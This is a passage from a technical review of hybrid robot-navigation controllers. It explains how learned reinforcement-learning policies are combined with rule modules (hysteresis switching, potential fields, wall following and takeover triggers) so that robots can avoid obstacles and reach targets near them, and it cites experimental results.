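A variable q records which policy is active and changes only when the measured position leaves that policy's region. Suppose the left policy's region reaches 10 centimetres to the right of the centre line, and the right policy's region reaches 10 centimetres to the left. If the left policy is active and the drone is 3 centimetres right of the line, a measurement error of 5 centimetres gives a reading of at most 8 centimetres right, which is still inside the region, so the drone keeps going left.

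De Priester and colleagues ran the new controller from y = 0, ±0.055 and ±0.15, once with each starting value of q, under the same noise that had caused the crash. The vehicle passed the obstacle every time. From ±0.055, the side it took depended on q, so the overlap is at least 0.11 wide, and they conclude that the controller withstands noise of 0.1. But an overlap of 0.11 may be too narrow. If errors can reach 0.1 in both directions, two readings of the same position can differ by 0.2. With an overlap from −0.055 to 0.055, a vehicle at y = 0 could get a reading of −0.1, switch to the right policy, then get a reading of 0.1 and switch back. An overlap wider than 0.2 would prevent this, and the true overlap may be that wide, since 0.11 is only a lower bound.

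In HyRL, learned policies do all the steering, and the only fixed rule switches between them. The same kind of rule works with hand-written controllers. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) uses hysteresis to switch between a controller that heads for the target and one that steers round the obstacle, and guarantees that the vehicle avoids the obstacle and reaches the target from any starting point. Murillo-González and Poveda switch between two potential fields, one for each side of the obstacle. In their simulations, the robot could switch fields only when the current field's value was at least 1 per cent higher than the other's, and had to switch at 10 per cent. The robot reached the target even when the camera failed to deliver half its images, though the scene had only one obstacle.

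### Several obstacles and adversarial noise

MultiHyRL extends the method to many obstacles and a more realistic vehicle, which has a heading and controls its speed and turning rate. The vehicle receives the distance and direction to the target and a 2-unit-wide overhead image of its surroundings. The researchers trained the policies with a single obstacle and used them with several. A second variable, alongside q, records which obstacle the vehicle is avoiding. This variable also has hysteresis, because the areas assigned to neighbouring obstacles overlap.

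de Priester and colleagues compared this controller with the original PPO policy in two layouts, one with eight obstacles and one with ten. They used four noise settings:

- no noise
- an error of 0.2 units in each position coordinate
- an error of 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, in heading
- an error of 0.05 units in each coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading

The errors changed sign at every control step, 20 times a second. This is the pattern that traps a vehicle at a critical point.

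The PPO policy got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starting points without noise, as expected from the topological argument about continuous policies, and from many with noise. The MultiHyRL controller reached the target from every starting point in all four settings, including with heading noise, and also when the obstacles had different sizes. Without noise, its paths were usually slightly longer than PPO's. The results are plotted paths without success rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other work.

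In another test, the obstacles moved, but more slowly than the vehicle, and the position error was 0.2. The PPO policy hit some of them, while the MultiHyRL controller hit none. The two controllers also played Capture the Flag with the same position error. MultiHyRL led 6 points to 1, mainly because the PPO policy kept getting stuck.

The obstacles in these layouts were far apart. MultiHyRL assumes that the vehicle never detects two obstacles at once, which in the main experiments required gaps of more than 2.8 units between obstacles. The example robot's lidar has a range of 4 metres in every direction, so the same assumption would require gaps of about 8 metres, and few warehouses or hospital corridors have that much room.

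### Are critical points too few to matter?

Critical points usually form a thin line, and a robot that starts at random will almost never be exactly on it. Murillo-González and Poveda note that much of the earlier work proves "almost global" convergence, meaning that the robot reaches its goal from every starting point except those in a set with zero area, such as this line.

Experiments with imitation learning, which trains a network to copy demonstrated commands, give this objection some support. If half the demonstrations go left and half go right, a network that minimises squared error learns their average, which is to go straight. *ODE Policy* (2026) shows a simulated path that hits the obstacle for this reason. Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, compared an averaging network with networks that pick one of the demonstrated ways. With two ways round an obstacle and identical starts, the averaging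 network's success rate was 72 percentage points lower. When small differences in the starting position indicated which way to go, the gap shrank to 13 points, and with slightly larger differences it disappeared.

More frequent decisions can also help. In another avoidance task, Yang found that two averaging networks went from complete failure to complete success when they chose new commands every 2 steps instead of every 10.

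Random sensor errors are also much less dangerous than alternating ones. The earlier drone moves 5 centimetres per step towards the side its sensor reports. If each 5-centimetre error is equally likely to be to the left or right, the drone has an even chance at every step of getting far enough from the line that later errors don't matter. It then needs about 14 steps to clear the pillar. If the sensor first detects the pillar from 3 metres away, the drone has 60 steps and the chance of a crash is less than one in a trillion. From 1 metre, it has only 20 steps and the chance is about 1 in 130.

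Noise can even help a robot reach its target. In *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, Elamvazhuthi (2026) adds random motion to a simple controller that heads for the target, and makes the noise fade to zero as the robot gets close. The robot then reaches the target with probability 1 from every starting point in any bounded, connected area with smooth edges. But the robot in this model bounces off obstacles, so the theorem doesn't rule out contact. The robot may also take a long time to escape from behind an obstacle with a hollow side.

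The strength of the objection therefore depends on where the robot works. Suppose an obstacle blocks the straight route in one run in 20, the drone is equally likely to start at any distance up to 0.7 metres from the obstacle's centre line, and starts within 5 centimetres of the line are at risk. Then 1 in 14 of the blocked runs is at risk, or one run in 280 overall. Even if all of these failed, the success rate would drop by only 0.36 percentage points, which fits the definition of a rare case. But robots in buildings do not start at random positions. If a robot follows the middle of an aisle and staff leave a trolley there, it approaches along the centre line every time. An attacker who can influence the position signal could also supply the alternating errors on purpose.

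### Can a policy learn to commit by itself?

The variable q is one bit of memory. A recurrent network, which passes information from each step to the next, could in principle learn to store the same bit without a separate switching rule.

*REKI* (2026) reports that memory reduced wavering in its system, which controls robot arms from camera images. A version trained without memory moved back and forth in 18.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 4.1 per cent for the version with memory. A single past image was enough to lower the share to 4.6 per cent. In cases where the version without memory wavered, the version with memory succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts.

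*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) compared two PPO policies on a simulated drone, one without memory and one with recurrent memory. The policy without memory levelled off at about 10 per cent success with three intruders in its airspace. The recurrent policy exceeded 75 per cent success at every stage and progressed to ten intruders. Memory may also help a policy estimate how intruders are moving, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from committing to one side.

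In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a geometric calculation to list the openings between obstacles near a walking robot. One network picks an opening, and another turns it into a movement. The robot's policy also receives its previous choice as an input. On new simulated maps, the policy succeeded in 95.2 per cent of runs, compared with at most 20 per cent for four methods that learned from the same demonstrations without the list of openings. The policy also worked on a physical two-legged robot without retraining.

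A hand-written rule can also waver. In the same study, a fixed rule that always picked the opening nearest the target, with no memory of its last choice, succeeded in 66.7 per cent of runs on the new maps and changed its choice more than three times as often as the learned policy. In one run on a familiar type of map, it changed its choice 42 times in 108 steps and then hit an obstacle. Rule modules and learned policies both need hysteresis, as does the switch between them, which can otherwise pass control back and forth. Memory may not explain the whole difference between the rule and the learned policy, because the policy was also trained to imitate a planner that had the entire map. Peng and colleagues did not test a version of the policy without the previous choice.

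A network with memory does not necessarily learn to use it. *SmoLSTM* (2026) explains that a network trained to copy demonstrations tends to react only to the current observation, because that is the quickest way to reduce its error. To counter this, the method hides the whole observation in 15 per cent of training steps, so that the network has to rely on its memory, and also trains it to predict what the scene will look like a few steps later.

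Some policies output a short sequence of commands at a time, which fixes the choice of side only until the sequence ends. According to *WarmPrior* (2026), the robot then wavers between left and right from one sequence to the next, and starting each new sequence close to the previous one keeps it on one route. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that the topological problem reappears when the policy chooses between whole sequences.

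Belabbas and Ko (2024), in *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization*, proved that a controller with continuously changing memory cannot bring a system to its target from every state unless the space of positions can be shrunk to a point without tearing. A floor with a pillar cannot be shrunk this way because a loop around the pillar gets caught on it. The argument about starting points also applies to a recurrent network with continuous outputs that begins every run with the same memory. If the robot passes left from some starting points and right from others, there is at least one from which it passes on neither side. Such a network can still choose a side early and then resist later sensor errors, which is most of the practical benefit. The theorem does not apply to HyRL because q jumps between two values.

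Committing to one side becomes a disadvantage when that side turns out to be blocked. Yang's network picks a side once and keeps it for the whole run. With varied starting positions, the final version reduced route changes from 1.38 to 0.35 per run and raised success from 74 to 91 per cent. But when an unseen wall blocked the chosen route, this network and the others that pick a side succeeded in only 33 to 48 per cent of runs. The vehicle then has to choose again, and HyRL's rule would not make it do so, because q changes only when the vehicle leaves its region.

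## Targets beside or behind an obstacle

A robot that commits to one side can get past a lone pillar halfway along its route, but it may still fail at the end if the target is close to an obstacle. Reaching the target then requires something the robot avoids elsewhere, such as driving close to a surface or temporarily moving away from the target.

### Three layouts

Suppose the example robot keeps a safety margin of 0.3 metres between its body and any obstacle. It needs that much to stop from full speed, because it travels 0.05 metres before the next control step and another 0.25 metres while braking. At a speed of v metres per second, the two distances are 0.1v and v² metres.

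The target may lie inside this margin, for example on the floor 0.25 metres in front of a shelf. The robot's radius is 0.2 metres, so the margin keeps its centre at least 0.5 metres from the shelf and therefore at least 0.25 metres from the target. A run succeeds only if the robot gets within 0.2 metres of the target. The robot would fit there, but the margin stops it 5 centimetres short.

The edge of an obstacle may hide the target. Suppose a cabinet 2 metres long stands across the route, with the target 0.6 metres behind it near one end. The robot knows the distance and direction to the target, but its lidar detects only the front of the cabinet, so it can't detect a bin beside the target until it comes round the end. If the bin is then only 0.2 metres away, a robot moving at full speed hits it.

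The target may also be behind a U-shaped wall. Suppose the U is 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres deep, its opening faces the robot, and the target is 0.5 metres beyond the closed end. A robot that heads straight for the target drives into the U and stops 0.5 metres from the closed end, 1 metre from the target. From there, the shortest path to the target that keeps the full margin from the wall is about 5.8 metres long and takes the robot as far as 2.7 metres from the target.

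### Reward for approaching, penalty for being close

Engineers often add a penalty for being near obstacles, as Hao did for the robot arm. When a target lies inside the penalized margin around an obstacle, this penalty works against the reward for moving toward the target, and the outcome depends on how the engineer applies the penalty.

Suppose the target is in an alcove 0.8 metres wide, and the robot has to drive 1 metre into it. The robot has 0.2 metres of clearance on each side, so it is inside the margin for the whole metre. It loses 1 point for every step there, and the discount factor is 0.99.

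At full speed, the robot needs 20 steps. Each step adds 0.5 points for progress and subtracts 1, for a total of about −9 points after discounting. The discounted arrival bonus is 82 points, which brings the total to about 73. At a careful 0.1 metres per second, the robot needs 100 steps and loses 0.9 points on each. Those losses add up to −57 points after discounting and the bonus falls to 37, so the total is about −20, which is lower than the zero the robot would score by staying outside.

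Slow entry is therefore the worst of the three choices, although the engineer wants it. The robot would do better to rush in, even if it crashed at the end of the alcove in four runs out of ten. If it crashed more often than that, the best policy would be to wait outside until time ran out.

Penalising the distance travelled inside the margin, instead of the time spent there, removes much of this problem. A penalty of 20 points per metre deducts the same total as before at full speed, but the slow entry now scores about 30 points. Discounting still favours the faster entry, so the reward needs a speed limit or a separate penalty for speed near obstacles.

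### Circling and stalling

With a discount factor of 0.99, the example reward makes driving out of the U-shaped wall and round it worth about 28 points more than staying at the closed end. But the robot loses 17 points of progress reward over the first 40 or so steps, before it starts to gain any. A policy that explores by making small random changes to its commands will rarely complete such a long retreat by chance, so it may never learn what the retreat is worth. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour loses about 7 points overall, so the best policy is to stay in the trap.

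A policy without memory can also trap a robot in a loop. If the policy is deterministic and nothing in the room moves, a robot that returns to an earlier position with the same heading and speed will repeat the same actions until time runs out, as happened with the looping policies in *ProDapt*.

A policy could learn to go round the example U without memory, because the U is only 1.5 metres deep and a lidar with a range of 4 metres detects the closed end from the opening. If the U were 5 metres deep, the closed end would be out of range and the U would look like an open corridor. A robot without memory that drove in, backed out and turned towards the target again would get the same readings as when it first arrived, so it would drive in again.

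Learned policies stall and wander in tests. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four policies in simulated kitchens. The policies turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movement commands, and were trained on demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. They failed in 3,748 of 7,500 runs, and every failed run lasted until the time limit. In one, the robot moved less than 3 millimetres in the last five seconds and ended 2.46 metres from its target. In another, it travelled 0.69 metres in the last five seconds but ended slightly further from the target than it was before them. The robot did not touch an obstacle in either run. Three of the policies received only the current observation and the fourth received 0.3 seconds of history, but Bae and colleagues did not test whether more memory would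 have helped. Another likely cause of many failures is that doors and people were unfamiliar kinds of target, which all four policies almost never reached.

### Rule-based controllers get stuck too

A rule module may fail at the same targets as the policy it is supposed to help. Potential fields are the best-known example. In the version that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes, each obstacle has a "distance of influence", beyond which it has no effect. The usual formulas for the forces are:

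pull = k · (distance to the target)

push = η · (1/d − 1/d₀) / d²

Here d is the distance from the robot's centre to the obstacle and d₀ is the distance of influence. The constants k and η set the strength of each force. Take k = 1, η = 0.0625 and d₀ = 1 metre, and let the robot drive straight at the target in front of the shelf:

| Distance to shelf (m) | Distance to target (m) | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
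| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

The pull toward the target and the push away from the shelf cancel half a metre from the shelf, so the robot stops 5 centimetres outside the success radius. This is a local minimum, a position short of the target where every small move scores worse under the controller's rule. At the target the pull is zero but the push is not, so the robot cannot settle exactly there for any positive η. Making η ten times smaller brings the robot to about 0.1 metres from the target, close enough to succeed, but it also makes the robot pass every other obstacle with less room.

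*Smooth Path Planning with Subharmonic Artificial Potential Field* (2024) credits Ge and Cui with identifying this problem, known as "goals nonreachable with obstacles nearby". It attributes the problem to the weak pull close to the target. With a constant pull of 1, the example robot would also stop about 0.1 metres from the target.

Another remedy is to weaken the push near the target. *Planning and Tracking Control of Full Drive-by-Wire Electric Vehicles in Unstructured Scenario* (2023) adds a factor that depends on the distance to the target, so that both forces are zero on arrival. If the engineer multiplies the push by the square of that distance in metres, the push at the old stopping point drops from 0.25 to 0.016 and the robot keeps going. But six metres from the target, the same factor makes every obstacle push 36 times as hard, so the engineer should cap it at 1. The remedy also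 removes most of the protection where the robot is closest to the shelf, so it is safe only if the robot moves slowly there.

Tuning the distance of influence is less predictable, because a setting between two good ones can still fail. *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (2020) found that, in a scene with two obstacles, a potential field worked well with a distance of 1 or 0.25, got stuck in a local minimum at 0.5, and began to oscillate at 0.1. *Control Strategies for Mobile Robot With Obstacle Avoidance* (2013) lists U-shaped obstacles and symmetrical pairs of obstacles as dead ends for the method. No setting of the constants reliably fixes the U-shaped case, because the robot has to move away from the target for several seconds while the pull toward the target opposes that movement.

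A* handles the U easily if it has a map, but it can fail at the shelf. To keep the robot clear of obstacles, planners usually enlarge each one by the robot's radius plus the margin, here 0.5 metres. The target then lies inside the enlarged shelf, so A* correctly reports that no route exists.

*Embodied Escaping* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how shrinking this enlargement affects a standard planner based on A*. The planner had to get a simulated square robot vacuum, 35 centimetres wide, out of tight spaces. With an enlargement of 25 centimetres, slightly more than the distance from the robot's centre to its corners, the planner found a path in 45.8 per cent of layouts, and the robot followed 90.8 per cent of those paths without a collision. With 18 centimetres, roughly half the robot's width, the planner found a path every time, but the robot collided on almost all of them. The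 overall success rate peaked at 48.3 per cent, at 23 centimetres. A learned policy reached 75.8 per cent on the same layouts. A fixed margin is therefore a poor rule in tight spaces, at least for a square robot, which needs more or less clearance depending on which way it is facing.

Hidden ground causes a different failure. A planner usually has to mark each part of its map as free or occupied, including ground the robot can't see. If it marks unseen ground as occupied, it finds no route to a target behind a cabinet. If it marks that ground as free, the robot may drive into whatever is there.

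Johnson, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation Unstructured Environments*, simulated a full-size off-road vehicle with a forward-facing depth camera. In one scene, the target was in a field behind a row of trees, and the vehicle had to turn sharply round the end of the row. In the other, a large obstacle in an alley hid two more obstacles behind it. The controllers all used a form of model predictive control (MPC) rather than a learned policy. This form of MPC tries many random command sequences and averages them, giving the most weight to those that score best.

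The controller that treated unseen ground as free collided in 92 of 100 runs at the trees and 95 of 100 in the alley when it searched 400 command sequences per step. With 4,000 sequences it collided in every run, because the more thorough search found faster routes through ground that the controller wrongly assumed was clear.

### Approaching from the open side

For a target close to a surface, the direction of approach determines how far the robot travels inside the margin. A robot that drives along the front of the shelf towards the target may travel a metre or more inside it. If the robot instead stops at a waypoint 0.8 metres out from the shelf, turns on the spot and drives straight in, only the last 5 centimetres are inside the margin. The rule module can choose this waypoint by checking which side of the target has the most free floor.

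Parking planners use a more elaborate version of this rule. *HOPE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned policy with Reeds-Shepp curves, which are the shortest paths between two positions for a car with a limited turning circle. They consist of straight lines and tight arcs that the car drives forwards or in reverse. The policy drives until the car is within 10 metres of the bay. From then on, the planner computes the shortest curves into the bay at each step and follows the shortest one that is free of collisions. If there is none, the policy keeps driving. The policy therefore has to reach a place from which a simple manoeuvre works.

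Jiang and colleagues tested each method 2,000 times in each of seven classes of parking scene. The table gives percentage success rates for the tightest parallel bays, which could be as little as 0.6 metres longer than the car, and for the harder scenes from a real car park. Hybrid A* is a version of A* that accounts for the car's turning circle. The action mask cuts the policy's speed so that its next step cannot hit anything.

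| Method | Tightest parallel bays | Harder car-park scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reeds-Shepp curves alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid A* | 16.8 | 85.6 |
| PPO alone | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| SAC alone | 18.9 | 32.7 |
| HOPE with PPO, no action mask | 62.4 | 75.4 |
| HOPE with SAC, no action mask | 23.4 | 57.2 |
| HOPE with PPO | 94.2 | 97.6 |
| HOPE with SAC | 97.5 | 98.0 |

The curve was almost useless by itself, because an unobstructed one rarely exists from the starting position. In the tightest bays, HOPE without the mask did only 4 or 5 points better than the plain learned policies, so most of the gain came from the mask. In the car-park scenes, it did 25 to 41 points better even without the mask. Part of that gain may come from HOPE's network, which also differs from a simpler design.

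The curve also takes over near the bay during training, which gives the policy early examples of successful parking. When Jiang and colleagues allowed the curve only within 1 metre of the target, success rates fell by less than 5 percentage points in nearly every class. The exception was HOPE with SAC in the harder car-park scenes, where the rate dropped from 98.0 to 89.1 per cent. The rule did not replace training on difficult cases. When the policy trained only on normal bays, its success rate in the tightest ones was 64.6 per cent with PPO and 77.6 per cent with SAC. The full planner also parked a real car, including in a dead end that required several changes of direction.

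Furniture complicates the choice of an open side. In another design that Bae and colleagues tested, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, chose waypoints from numbered points on a picture of the kitchen. The robot stopped before it reached the goal in 208 runs, and 108 of these involved an obstacle on a table, such as a wine glass. The list of things to avoid had apparently left out the table, which then blocked the robot. A target on a table would cause the same difficulty. In a design that kept the robot clear of the tables, it stayed about 0.6 metres from the objects on them, whatever clearance the model specified. The example robot could never get within 0.2 metres of such a target. Its engineer should instead give it a point on the floor beside the table, on a side where the robot has room to stand.

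### A smaller margin at low speed

The margin of 0.3 metres is a stopping distance, so it can shrink when the robot slows down. At 0.1 metres per second, the example robot stops within 2 centimetres. A rule module could limit the robot to that speed near the target and reduce the margin to 10 centimetres, which leaves 8 centimetres for errors in the lidar and the estimated position. The robot can then reach both the target in front of the shelf and the one in the alcove. The module restores the full margin as soon as the robot leaves the area, because a reduced margin at full speed would be dangerous.

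Driving the metre into the alcove slowly takes 10 seconds, a sixth of the example's time limit. A controller that slows down too much can run out of time. Bae and colleagues saw 17 runs with one method time out without any contact, after the model had set the speed near the obstacle to about a fifth of normal. When time ran out, the robot was on average 0.57 metres from the obstacle and 1.78 metres from its goal. The low speed should apply only over the short distance where the robot needs the smaller margin.

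### Following the wall

To escape from the U, the robot has to ignore the direction of the target for a while. A wall-following rule keeps the wall at a constant distance on one side, for example the right. The rule also needs a condition for leaving the wall, because if the robot turned back towards the target as soon as the way ahead looked clear, it would drive back into the U.

A safer condition uses one stored number, the distance to the target at the point where the robot got stuck, which is 1 metre in the example. The robot follows the inside of the U, goes round the tip of one arm and drives up the outside. It first gets closer than 1 metre just after it rounds the back corner, and from there the way to the target is clear. The drive is about 6.2 metres long and takes 12 seconds at full speed.

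*Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller built around this condition. The controller uses two learned functions, or certificates: a barrier function, which indicates from the lidar readings whether the robot is too close to an obstacle, and a Lyapunov function, which shrinks towards zero as the robot approaches the target. At each step, the controller looks for a command that satisfies both. If there is none, it stores the current value of the Lyapunov function and explores the edge of the obstacle, still subject to the barrier function. It heads for the target again once the Lyapunov function falls below a set fraction of the stored value.

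The exploration is a random walk that stays near the obstacle's surface, so it is not a deterministic rule module. Dawson and colleagues modelled it on the right-hand rule for mazes, and always choosing the same side would make it deterministic.

The controller had no collisions in 500 random simulated layouts. It reached the target within 10 seconds in 93.2 per cent of runs, and Dawson and colleagues attribute the failures to layouts where obstacles hid the target. Some of those runs might have succeeded with a longer limit, since even the direct escape from the example U takes more than 10 seconds. An MPC controller that followed obstacle edges when stuck reached the target in 90.4 per cent of runs and avoided collisions in 99.6 per cent. Dawson and colleagues also ran their controller on a small wheeled robot, which escaped from a trap and avoided an obstacle that someone threw into its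 path. A mapping system with a DWA planner got stuck when the new obstacle appeared, and recovered only after it turned the robot on the spot to rebuild the map.

Wall following does not help the robot reach a target inside the margin. Dawson and colleagues assume in their proof that there is a path to the target along which the robot can satisfy the barrier condition, and no such path exists if the target is too close to the obstacle. The robot would circle the obstacle indefinitely, so the rule module should check for this case first and reduce the margin.

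### Searching the hidden side

To reach a target behind an edge, the robot has to enter ground it has not yet seen, slowly enough to stop within the floor it can see. With 0.2 metres of visible free floor ahead, the example robot can drive at up to 0.4 metres per second, because it travels 0.04 metres before it starts braking and 0.16 metres while braking. At 0.3 metres per second it needs only 0.12 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 0.08 metres. A wider turn round the end of the cabinet also helps, because the lidar can then scan more of the floor behind the cabinet before the robot gets there.

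Johnson and colleagues got this caution without a separate speed rule. Their visibility-aware controller predicts which ground the camera would see along each candidate path, and unseen ground raises the expected penalty for a collision. With 400 command sequences, it failed in 16 of 100 runs at the trees, none of which were collisions, and in 9 of 100 in the alley, 4 of which were collisions. A controller with the full map failed in 6 runs at the trees and 3 in the alley. The visibility-aware vehicle took 9 per cent longer than that controller at the trees and 2.5 per cent longer in the alley. At the trees, it took a wider path into the field and made up some of the time by driving faster where it could see.

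If the robot finds the space behind one end of the cabinet blocked, the rule module should send it round the other end. The rule module also needs a condition for giving up. If nothing in the room moves and the robot follows an obstacle all the way round without getting closer to the target than where it started, it cannot reach the target at its current margin. The robot can then try once more with the smaller margin at low speed, or stop and report the target as unreachable.

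## Handing control to the rules and taking it back

Following a wall or creeping round a blind corner only helps if the rule module starts and stops driving at the right moments. A takeover design consists of a trigger, which is the test that gives the rule module control, a fallback, which is what the module does while it drives, and a handback, which returns control to the learned policy. If the trigger comes too late, the robot has too little room to carry out the fallback, and if the handback comes too early, the robot can end up back in the situation that triggered the takeover.

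### A switch based on distance

Fan and colleagues trained one policy with PPO for a whole group of robots and then put a hand-written switch around it. Ten times a second, the switch compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with two fixed radii and with the distance to the target:

1. If the nearest obstacle is outside the larger "safe radius", or is further away than the target, a PID controller drives the robot towards the target.
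2. Otherwise, if the nearest obstacle is inside the smaller "risk radius", a cautious mode takes over.
3. In all other cases, the learned policy drives.

The cautious mode still uses the learned network. If the robot is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, half its top speed, the mode commands a stop. Below that speed, it divides every laser distance by 1.25, which makes obstacles appear 20 per cent closer, and feeds the shortened distances to the network. It then limits the resulting command to 0.5. The robot therefore moves more slowly and keeps further from obstacles, but the cautious mode does not correct a wrong turn by the network.

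The order of the tests matters when the target is close to an obstacle. Suppose the example robot drives straight at a target 0.25 metres in front of a shelf. The shelf is always further away than the target, so PID drives all the way in, even inside the risk radius. This is safe if nothing moves and the lidar detects every obstacle. The robot's body extends 0.2 metres from its centre and no obstacle is closer than the target, so the body cannot touch anything before the centre is within 0.2 metres of the target, by which point the run has succeeded. A robot with a wider body would need an extra allowance in the comparison.

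In this design, the rules cover easy situations as well as dangerous ones. Fan and colleagues noticed that their policy drove in curves across open floor and sometimes wandered around a target it had nearly reached. They explain that the policy samples its commands at random during training, and driving exactly straight or turning exactly on the spot takes up a tiny part of the range of possible commands, so the policy almost never experiences a perfectly straight run. They also cite sensor noise during training, which makes precise control harder to learn, and differences between simulated and physical robots. A PID controller can drive in a straight line without any training.

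They would have preferred to learn the two radii from data, but found it hard to guarantee that a learned switch would reliably recognise emergencies. The published values, 0.1 for the safe radius and 0.8 for the risk radius, are probably swapped. As printed, PID would control the robot at every distance above 0.1 and the cautious mode at nearly every distance below it, so the learned policy would never take control.

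In one simulated test, robots started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side. With up to 15 robots, the policy succeeded every time with or without the switch. With 20, the success rate was 98.27 per cent for the policy alone and 100 per cent with the switch. The switch made more difference in conditions unlike training. When ten robots could drive at three times the training speed, about 20 per cent got stuck using the policy alone, but almost none did with the switch. At double the training speed, the switch kept the collision rate below 10 per cent.

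In crowded conditions, with one robot per square metre, slightly more robots got stuck with the switch than without it, although far fewer collided. The cautious mode had held robots back in places where the policy alone would have hit something.

*A hierarchical navigation decision-making method for UAV swarms in unknown communication-constrained environments* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reuses the scheme for drones that cannot communicate with each other. Each drone slows down near obstacles, uses PID in open space and follows the learned policy in between. The paper's list of rules omits the comparison between the target and the nearest obstacle. A drone with a target beside a wall would therefore fly the last stretch under the learned policy or in the cautious mode. The policy of Fan and colleagues tended to wander on that stretch.

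### What the trigger measures

Distance is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the robot is getting closer to the obstacle. Other triggers use a predicted collision, a blocked route or a lack of progress. The table applies one version of each to the example robot.

| Situation | Obstacle within 0.3 m | Collision predicted within 1.5 s | Obstacle on the route | Less than 0.1 m gained in 3 s |
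|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along a wall, 0.25 m from it | Yes | No | No | No |
| A person will cross 0.6 m ahead in 1.2 s | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pillar 2 m ahead, robot at full speed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Circling near the target on open floor | No | No | No | Yes |

The distance trigger produces a false alarm at the wall and misses the other three situations. Designers therefore often combine several triggers, which catches more failures but also produces more false alarms.

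The simplest way to predict a collision is to divide the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A pillar 0.6 metres ahead of a robot moving at half a metre per second is 1.2 seconds away. A wall alongside the robot isn't getting closer, so it doesn't trigger an alarm. With moving obstacles, the controller also has to estimate their speeds and assume they will keep moving the same way.

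A learned model can make the prediction instead. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a network uses camera images to predict the result of each candidate movement. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it missed 14 per cent of collisions, compared with 52 per cent for a rule-based detector. However, a full decision typically took 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, in which time the example robot travels 30 centimetres. Zhong and colleagues therefore use the network only to rank the candidates, and a separate rule-based check, which takes 14 milliseconds, rejects the unsafe ones.

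Sharma and colleagues reverse the usual roles. DWA drives by default, and a planner trained with SAC takes over when something blocks the route. The switch joins eight waypoints from the global route with straight lines and checks whether an obstacle lies on any of them. Checking boxes around the waypoints would be less reliable, because small boxes miss obstacles in the gaps and large ones make a narrow passage look blocked. To filter out sensor noise, the switch brings in the learned planner only after three blocked checks in a row. At five checks a second, that happens 0.4 seconds after the first blocked check.

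Sharma and colleagues ran each planner ten times in each of three tests on a physical robot. The table gives the average time and the share of runs with a collision.

| Test | DWA alone | Learned planner alone | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding route through a doorway | 21.8 s, 50% | 37.2 s, 0% | 21.1 s, 0% |
| Cardboard figure on the route | 30.7 s, 100% | 28.5 s, 0% | 23.6 s, 0% |
| Pedestrian walking at the robot | 27.5 s, 100% | 33.1 s, 0% | 27.1 s, 0% |

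The switch avoided collisions as well as the learned planner and was about a quarter faster. DWA would probably do better in normal use, because Sharma and colleagues had turned off the global replanning that usually helps it. The lidar also could not detect very close objects, so when DWA brought the robot too near an obstacle, the lidar sometimes stopped detecting it and the robot drove into it. An extra short-range sensor prevented these collisions, but the robot then moved back and forth in front of the obstacle without getting past.

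**Lack of progress.** A progress trigger can catch a failure without identifying its cause. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Vision-Language-Action Policy with Progress-Aware Hybrid Execution for UAV Waypoint Navigation*, use one on a simulated drone. They trained the policy to copy a scripted controller, not by reinforcement learning. The rule module stores the drone's smallest distance to the target so far, and takes over in either of two cases:

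- eight steps in a row have each failed to beat the stored distance by more than 0.08 metres
- the drone is more than 1.5 metres further away than the stored distance

While the rule module controls the drone, it works through a fixed list of rules. It stops the drone if it is close to the target, sidesteps any nearby obstacle, corrects the height and then the heading if needed, and otherwise flies forward.

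The policy alone reached none of 60 targets, although it had matched the scripted controller's commands about 93 per cent of the time on recorded flights. With simple rules that forced a stop near the target and blocked wrong changes of height, it reached 37. Adding the progress trigger raised the total to 59. In the best version, which also slowed the drone near the target, the rules changed the policy's command on 32 per cent of steps.

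But Xu and colleagues also trained two more policies in the same way, and with the same rules these reached only 49 and 39 of 60 targets. Together the three policies reached 147 of 180, or 81.7 per cent. The hand-written rules alone reached 49 of 60, also 81.7 per cent, so the learned policy added nothing on average in this simple environment. One gap in the triggers is that the rules don't overrule a policy that commands a stop far from the target, which can end the run.

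The progress margin also has to suit the drone's speed. Within 1.8 metres of the target, the drone flies at no more than 0.65 metres per second, or about 5 centimetres per 0.08-second step. The module updates the stored distance at every step and counts a step as progress only if it shortens that distance by 8 centimetres. If the drone moves exactly as commanded, the rules therefore take over after eight steps, even during a perfect slow approach. Measuring the total gain over a few seconds avoids this.

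Detours are a harder problem for progress triggers. To get out of the U-shaped wall, the example robot has to move from 1 metre to 2.7 metres away from its target. The 1.5-metre limit would interrupt a policy that was doing this correctly, and a rule that steers towards the target would then send the robot back in. If there is a map, measuring progress along a planned route is better.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, do this as part of a detector for deadlocks, in which robots block each other and none can advance. Any one of three signs triggers it:

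- a robot and at least one neighbour are both slow, and the neighbour is not moving towards its next waypoint
- a robot has not reached its next waypoint within a time limit
- two robots are each other's most urgent collision risk and will soon meet or come too close

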